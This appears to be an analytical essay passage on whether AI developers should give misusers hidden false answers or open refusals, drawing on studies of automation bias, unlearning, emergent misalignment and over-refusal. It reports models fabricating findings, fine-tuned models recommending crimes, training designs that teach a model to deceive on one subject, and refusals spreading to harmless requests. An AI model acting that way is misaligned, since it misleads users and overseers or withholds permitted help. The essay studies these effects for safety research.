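Training and experience help users catch wrong answers, but not enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. About 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others,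 a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The scores also include the three cases where both groups received correct advice, so the gap probably understates the harm from each wrong answer.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hidden substitute would appear in similar conditions, because the model that gives it is usually reliable on everything else.

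Both medical studies compare wrong advice with right advice. Neither had a group whose AI declined to answer, so neither measures d, the difference between wrong advice and none. A doctor who gets a refusal may make mistakes too, so d is probably smaller than the gaps in these studies suggest. But d is unlikely to be zero, at least for the very experienced radiologists, who would probably rate more than 45.5% of mammograms correctly without any suggestion.

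### A false answer inside a long task

More and more requests come from AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and may use each answer without a person reading it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, starts from a simple model in which errors are independent and any error ruins the task. If a hidden filter corrupts 1% of the answers and nothing else goes wrong, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents don't follow this model closely, because they sometimes recover from errors and sometimes get permanently stuck in a loop after one mistake.

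An open refusal might halt the same tasks, but the agent or its owner would know where the problem was. Unlike a plausible substitute, a refusal provides an error signal. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, found that most of them eventually recovered from explicit errors, but that they struggled with long tasks when no error signal prompted them to act.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent can store a wrong figure or assumption early on, treat it as correct in later steps, and produce a final result that is consistent with itself but false. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs on three agent tests and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved agents similarly building on their own earlier errors.

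These mistakes arose by accident, and none of the four works tested deliberate substitutes. But an agent is unlikely to check a planted error more carefully than one of its own. If an engineer's agent checks with a chatbot whether a software patch closes a security hole and gets a false yes, it may mark the job as finished. The harm then falls on the software's users, most of whom never contacted the chatbot.

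The same mechanism can slow down an attacker's agent. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described attackers who used Claude to run much of an operation. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they still breached some targets. Nobody planted these errors, but they suggest that false answers can delay even skilled attackers without stopping them.

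### Skilled and unskilled misusers

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) argue that plausible misinformation may deter misuse more effectively than refusals. A determined person can easily recognise a refusal as a safeguard and may look elsewhere, whereas a misleading answer can make them more confident in an approach that won't work.

Their experiment didn't test this claim. It compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet, and the first group was about four times as accurate on difficult biology questions. Nobody was assigned to receive refusals or misleading answers. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards, so there were also few refusals to study.

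The results suggest how novices might respond to a substitute. Of the novices who had access to models, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed doubt about which model to believe. But their checks were not very reliable, since their accuracy was about 45% when they reported 100% confidence in an answer. A false answer from one model might therefore fool many novices, but they could also see it contradicted by a second model from a company that doesn't use substitutes.

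In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without language models for eight weeks, on tasks modelled on work in virology. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely as the others to request the right ones.

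Wrong answers seem to have cancelled out the novices' head start on that task, but didn't leave them clearly worse off than people with only the internet. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot wrong answers and work around them, while novices may not know enough to recognise them. The wrong answers in this trial were accidental, and newer models give fewer of them, so deliberately substituted ones might do more damage than these did.

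Together, these studies suggest that G is limited for both novices and experts. A false answer fools novices most easily, but most of them would fail anyway, so it prevents little extra harm. Experts are more likely to succeed, but they are also more likely to notice that the answer is wrong. Deception helps most against people with intermediate skill, who could succeed with correct information but can't tell that the answer is false. Nobody knows how many misusers fit that description.

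A substitute answer that fools a misuser would fool an honest user with the same knowledge at least as easily. A misuser expects safeguards, which gives them a reason to distrust the reply that a student doesn't have. Publicity would widen this difference, because people who want to get around a safeguard will read about it and most students won't. A developer therefore can't easily design a substitute that fools misusers but not honest users.

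### If the capability is really gone

In the cases so far, the model could give the dangerous answer, and a filter prevented it. A refusal is useful to the attacker there because the model still has the answer they want. If the developer has truly removed the capability, the attacker may find a wording that avoids the refusal and still get nothing useful. In the example with 100 attempts, the four replies that got past the filter would be as worthless as the decoys.

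Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of their models' training data. When asked about dry lips, one of the models replied that they can be a symptom of cancer. A developer who wants misusers to get false answers would hardly need to add any, because a model like this already produces them. But honest users would get them too, unless the developer trains the model to decline.

Concealment protects very little in this situation. G no longer includes the benefit of keeping attackers from finding a rewording that works, only the time they waste on false answers. The harm to honest users stays the same or grows, because the model has no correct answer to give when the filter makes a mistake. Misusers can still learn from an open refusal that they should look elsewhere, but they probably know that already if the developer has announced the removal.

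With a downloadable model, users can also try to train the missing knowledge back in, and they may learn from a refusal what to restore. How much that matters depends on how the developer removed the knowledge. Rathi and Radford needed about 13 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge in a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical words as in a model of the same size that had unlearned it after training. Even for the unlearned model, the obstacle is the work of retraining, and a few false answers would add little to it.

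Partial removal falls in between. If the model still answers the easier questions correctly, an attacker who gets past a refusal may gain something, but only up to the level of those questions. The argument for hiding the removal gets weaker as the removal becomes more thorough.

### What would settle the question

Researchers have measured how often people believe wrong advice, how overconfident novices are, and how decoys affect some attack programs. The figure of 100 malicious requests in 100,000 is invented. The other inputs are mostly guesses: how much harm deception prevents, how much narrower a hidden filter can be, and how much worse a false answer is than a refusal.

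A developer could compare a narrow and a broad filter by running both on the same traffic without letting either change the replies. Reviewers would then classify a sample of the flagged requests as honest, malicious or unclear. This would give a good estimate of how many honest users each filter catches. The estimate of the malicious share would be poorer, because if one request in a thousand were malicious, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten, and reviewers can't always recognise intent.

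Measuring how these responses affect people calls for a randomised trial on a harmless subject, such as the repair of an obscure machine. Some participants would stand in for misusers and earn a bonus for obtaining restricted facts by any means the rules allow. Others would need an answer to the same question for an ordinary task. Each participant would get an open refusal, a disclosed hand-over or a hidden substitute. The trial should include novices and experts, and let some consult other sources. It should also use two models, one that has the restricted knowledge and one that never learned it.

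The researchers would record how many people in each group found the right answer, how long it took them, and how many acted on a wrong one. With 200 people per group, they would usually detect a difference between rates of 50% and 65%. Hidden substitution could be justified if it delayed the stand-in misusers far longer than a refusal did, and if the narrower filter spared enough honest users to make up for those it misled. If people with other sources found the right answer about as quickly after a substitute as after a refusal, hidden substitution would have almost no benefit to offset the harm to honest users.

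## Does the trained response spread beyond the removed domain?

The calculations so far count only the harm from answers about the removed domain. But training a model to respond a certain way in that domain changes parameters it also uses for other subjects. A model trained to give false answers about virology might become less truthful about tax law, and one trained to decline virology questions might start declining gardening questions.

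### Bad code and bad advice

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48.

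As a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The bad behaviour largely disappeared, which suggests that the spread depends on the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect with bad advice. The researchers chose eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions on each subject and gave every question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. The model became misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on correct ones. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a model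 trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting.

The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones. This matters for substitution because a developer who wants substitute answers to go unnoticed would also make them technically detailed, with subtle errors. Wrong answers about mathematics and science had about as much effect as wrong medical advice, so the training answers don't have to be dangerous to have this effect.

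Results vary a lot between models. After Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the security-course version, so this control did not reduce misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. Only one became notably misaligned, with 18% of its answers affected.

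### How closely substitution resembles bad advice

Telling a patient that ibuprofen and warfarin are safe to take together is the kind of answer found in the subtly wrong health data. A developer who trained a model on thousands of such substitute answers would be repeating the OpenAI experiment, except for any retain-set data mixed in.

Other substitutes are less similar to the training data that caused misalignment. A vague but true answer resembles the correct advice in the controls, which caused no misalignment. An invented genre for a fictional author is false but harmless, and the evidence on harmless data is less clear. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences as a case of emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1, so data that seems innocent isn't always safe.

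The format of the training data also seems to matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. On this evidence, Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains on the text of novels with some words replaced, should be less risky than Mekala and colleagues' method, which trains on invented answers to questions.

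Unlearning also differs in its proportion of false answers, because it usually includes retain-set data. Wang and colleagues varied this proportion in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong for health advice, and three-quarters for code. They found no misalignment at 5%, but they tested for malice and illegal suggestions, and a model can become less honest without becoming malicious. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which training data with only 1% misaligned samples reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%.

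A model trained on substitutes might also simply learn to guess more. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested how a model's behaviour changes when its training answers contain facts it doesn't know. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the same prompts each time, always with 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, and varied the share of factual claims that the model already knew. They then asked it for biographies of 500 people:

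| Claims in the training answers that the model already knew | Biographies declined | Claims supported in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The unfamiliar claims came from ordinary human-written answers and weren't deliberately false, but they still taught the model to state things it didn't know, even about people unrelated to the training prompts. A substitute answer also trains a model to assert something it doesn't know. This kind of spread seems more likely than the model becoming malicious, and a developer who tested only for malicious answers would miss it.

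### Side effects of unlearning

Nobody appears to have trained a model to give substitute answers about a removed domain and then compared its honesty on other subjects with that of a model trained to abstain. Gu and colleagues measured honesty on the retain set, but none of their nine unlearning methods trains a model to give substitute answers.

The nearest test is *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), which audits Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model. One language model compared the unlearned model's answers with those of the original Llama 2 and proposed differences between them. Another then used each proposed difference to guess which model had written new answers. None of the 135 differences proposed for prompts about personality and values held up, but about 10 of the 50 for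 prompts about people and other real entities did. On these prompts, the unlearned model left more blanks, assigned people the wrong roles and invented vague accounts. The effects were mild, and even the most reliable difference scored only 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect identification.

This is some evidence that harmless substitutes don't give a model a worse character, though they may make it less accurate about real people. The audit can't separate the effect of the substitutes from the effect of removing the books, because it included no version trained to abstain. It could also have missed rare bad answers, because it examined typical ones.

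Pope and colleagues found more unintended changes when they overwrote ten facts in a Llama 3 model by editing its weights directly. About 41 of the 135 proposed differences in personality and values were confirmed. The edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception, and it drifted into talking about Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because of the edited facts. Overwriting a fact resembles substitution because a new answer replaces the old one, but the damage may have come from how the method alters the weights.

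In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning in one domain affects others, though their models unlearned refusals instead of knowledge. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they reduced refusals of cybersecurity requests from 67% to 6%. Refusals on general safety topics also fell, from 94% to 64%, while refusals on most other subjects changed little. Unlearning the safety refusals had much broader effects, cutting refusals of cybersecurity requests from 67% to 10% and of biased requests from 96.5% to 39.5%. A narrow change can affect other subjects, and how far it spreads depends on which subject the developer changes. But this experiment made the models too compliant, which is a different problem from making them untruthful.

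### When refusals spread

Abstention also spreads, and the evidence for this is more direct. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model to decline requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about elections. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 40,000 manipulative requests paired with refusals. The model then declined 85% of such requests, up from 9%. It also refused 74% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 2%. The training also reduced unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests from 26% to 0.1%.

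That training data contained no questions the model should answer, so the 74% is close to a worst case. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports much less spread from a method that trains a model to reply "No idea" about chosen topics. On 400 questions about neighbouring topics, each asked in ten wordings, the model gave a refusal or a broken string of refusal words 4.2% of the time. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9% for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

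Becker and colleagues' main experiment shows the same trade-off when the aim is to make a model admit ignorance in general. Their method, Recall Rewrite, checks every factual claim in a training answer by asking the untrained model about it in five different ways. If the model can't recall the claim consistently, another model removes it from the answer, and if too little remains, it replaces the answer with a refusal. They tested the result on three sets of questions, each half answerable and half not. The rates for answerable questions below follow from their published figures:

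| What makes a question unanswerable | Correct refusals, ordinary training | Correct refusals, Recall Rewrite | False refusals, ordinary training | False refusals, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Invented word in place of a real one | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The model declined more of the questions it should decline, but also about twice as many of those it could have answered. Overall accuracy rose by a few points on two sets and fell slightly on the third, so much of the change was a general increase in refusals. On a separate instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, which require little factual knowledge.

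On the last set, Recall Rewrite avoids 28 more bad answers per 100 unanswerable questions but loses 23 more answers per 100 answerable ones. This trade is good in medicine but poor in a writing assistant, because its value depends on the penalties in Chow's rule.

### Knowledge holes

A model may also fail on harmless questions because the removal itself damaged nearby knowledge. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) calls these failures knowledge holes. A question reveals one if it is valid, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

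Ko and colleagues searched for holes in the unlearned model's knowledge in two ways. To test adjacent knowledge, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, a forget set with instructions for mixing a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. To test latent knowledge, meaning more distant subjects, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept only the worst failures.

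Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10, and a 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or nonsensical. Three of the unlearning methods removed harmful material on subjects such as drugs and weapons, and RMU removed material on hazardous biology.

| Unlearning method | Adjacent questions rated 1 | Latent questions rated 1 | MMLU accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, reversed training plus irrelevant answers | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
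| GAKL, reversed training | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPOGD, a gentler form of reversed training | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU, scrambled internal activity | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

Before unlearning, no adjacent question and at most 1% of latent questions got a rating of 1. After RMU, the model couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. The standard benchmark showed little of the damage.

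The 98.7% shows that a search can find bad failures, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one, because the search selected questions for failure. The adjacent questions are a fairer sample because Ko and colleagues wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's answers, though there were only 105 for RMU and 161 for the other methods.

The holes were hard to repair. When Ko and colleagues retrained the LLMU model on the questions it had failed, its answers improved, but harmful answers returned in 10% or 90% of cases, depending on the training method. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent questions rated 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, and they found more latent holes each time they searched. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal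 Large Language Models* (2026) provides preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also process images.

These holes appear whether the developer prefers abstention or substitution, but the trained response probably affects what users see in them. A model trained to abstain might decline a question that falls into a hole, while one trained to substitute might invent an answer. LLMU comes closest to testing this, because it trains the model to give irrelevant answers to forget-set prompts. It lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, from 6.7 to 5.1, a larger drop than the other methods caused. Ko and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant answers caused the larger drop, but LLMU also differs from the other methods in other ways.

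### Why narrow training has broad effects

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. One feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

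Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. When new training rewards wrong advice about cars, it strengthens a bad character, because that makes such advice more likely, and the character's other habits become stronger too. A general trait such as "give bad answers" may therefore be easier to learn than "give bad answers about cars and good ones about everything else". Reinforcement learning produced the same effect, even though the model received only a score for each answer, with no examples to copy.

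Nadaf found that blocking a small set of internal directions associated with a reckless character during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But the model then failed to learn the narrow behaviour as well, so the narrow behaviour and the broader misalignment may be hard to separate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found none that clearly improved behaviour elsewhere without making the model learn the narrow task less well.

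Refusals seem to spread through a shared mechanism. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from a model's internal activity for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, such as declining to help with a crime or saying that a task is beyond the model's abilities. The directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but steering the model along any of them made it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. This fits Son and colleagues' finding that the decision to refuse forms in a model before the reason for refusing does.

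Refusals can be controlled somewhat more narrowly. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that refusal involves several dimensions.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how each training step that teaches a model to refuse a toxic prompt also makes it more likely to refuse any prompt it processes in a similar way. After such training, models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. Close neighbours therefore cause false refusals here, as they did for the image classifiers.

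### Keeping the response within its domain

If a model can satisfy its training objective by refusing everything, the training data should also include questions it should answer, called a retain set. The choice of these questions matters more than their number. López-Ávila and colleagues paired manipulative requests with harmless ones on the same topic. In a separate comparison, adding about 5,000 of these harmless counterparts reduced false refusals near the boundary from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell only from 92% to 88%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly reports strong over-refusal when the harmless examples come from a general collection, and much less when they reuse the innocent parts of the harmful prompts. If the removed domain is virology, a good retain set would include many questions about bacteria, vaccines and cell membranes.

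The mostly well-behaved models in *Activation Oracles* suggest that retain-set data can also limit the spread of bad answers. An alternative is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that this penalty could stop a model from learning a harmless new task, while mixing in ordinary examples did not. Repairing a model afterwards also seems to take little data. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in their insecure-code model to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code.

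But a model that passes the usual tests may still misbehave in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model associates it with the request. All three could leave bad behaviour that returned when a prompt contained certain triggers, which were hard to predict. This is a particular problem for substitution, because the developer wants the model to be untruthful in one context and honest in all others.

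A developer could train the response to appear only for questions that closely match the forget set. This protects other subjects but misses reworded questions. *CURaTE* (2026) describes an unlearning method, O3, that seemed to forget science questions, scoring between 5% and 21% on them at different stages, but forgot much less when the researchers changed the wording slightly.

A separate classifier avoids much of the problem because it can trigger a prewritten abstention without any change to the main model, though it can't repair gaps in the model's knowledge. A developer who wanted to use substitute answers could train them into a small set of extra parameters and switch these on only for flagged requests. This training would then not lead the model to give false answers in other conversations, but honest users whose requests were flagged would still be misled.

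### Comparing abstention and substitution in one model

The direct test would start with one model that has lost medicine and train several copies of it on the same 5,000 medical questions. The copies would differ only in the answers:

- an open abstention
- a false answer that could hurt someone
- a false answer on a point where an error is harmless
- a vague but true answer
- a false answer to a prompt that openly asks for an invented one

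The last copy follows the same reasoning as the security-course control. The harmless false answers are the most informative case, because they would show whether falsehood spreads when nobody could mistake it for malice. Every copy would train on the same retain-set data, and one additional copy would train only on that data, to show the effect of the removal alone.

The researchers would then ask each copy about history, law and cooking. They would count confident false statements, refusals of questions the original model could answer, and false replies about whether the developer had restricted anything. Some questions should imitate the style of the medical ones, in case the effect appears only in a familiar context. The researchers would need about 1,150 questions per copy to distinguish a 2% rate of false statements from a 4% rate. They should also repeat the training with several random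 seeds.

A second round could use the design from *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), which hides a small set of deceptive question-and-answer pairs in a larger set of accurate ones to try to train a model that deceives on one subject and stays accurate on the rest. Varying the size of the deceptive set would show how many substitutes a developer can train in before the model becomes less honest on other subjects. If even a few harmless substitutes have this effect, developers should not train any into a model. If only the abstaining copy gets worse, by refusing too much, it would be better to leave abstention to a classifier.
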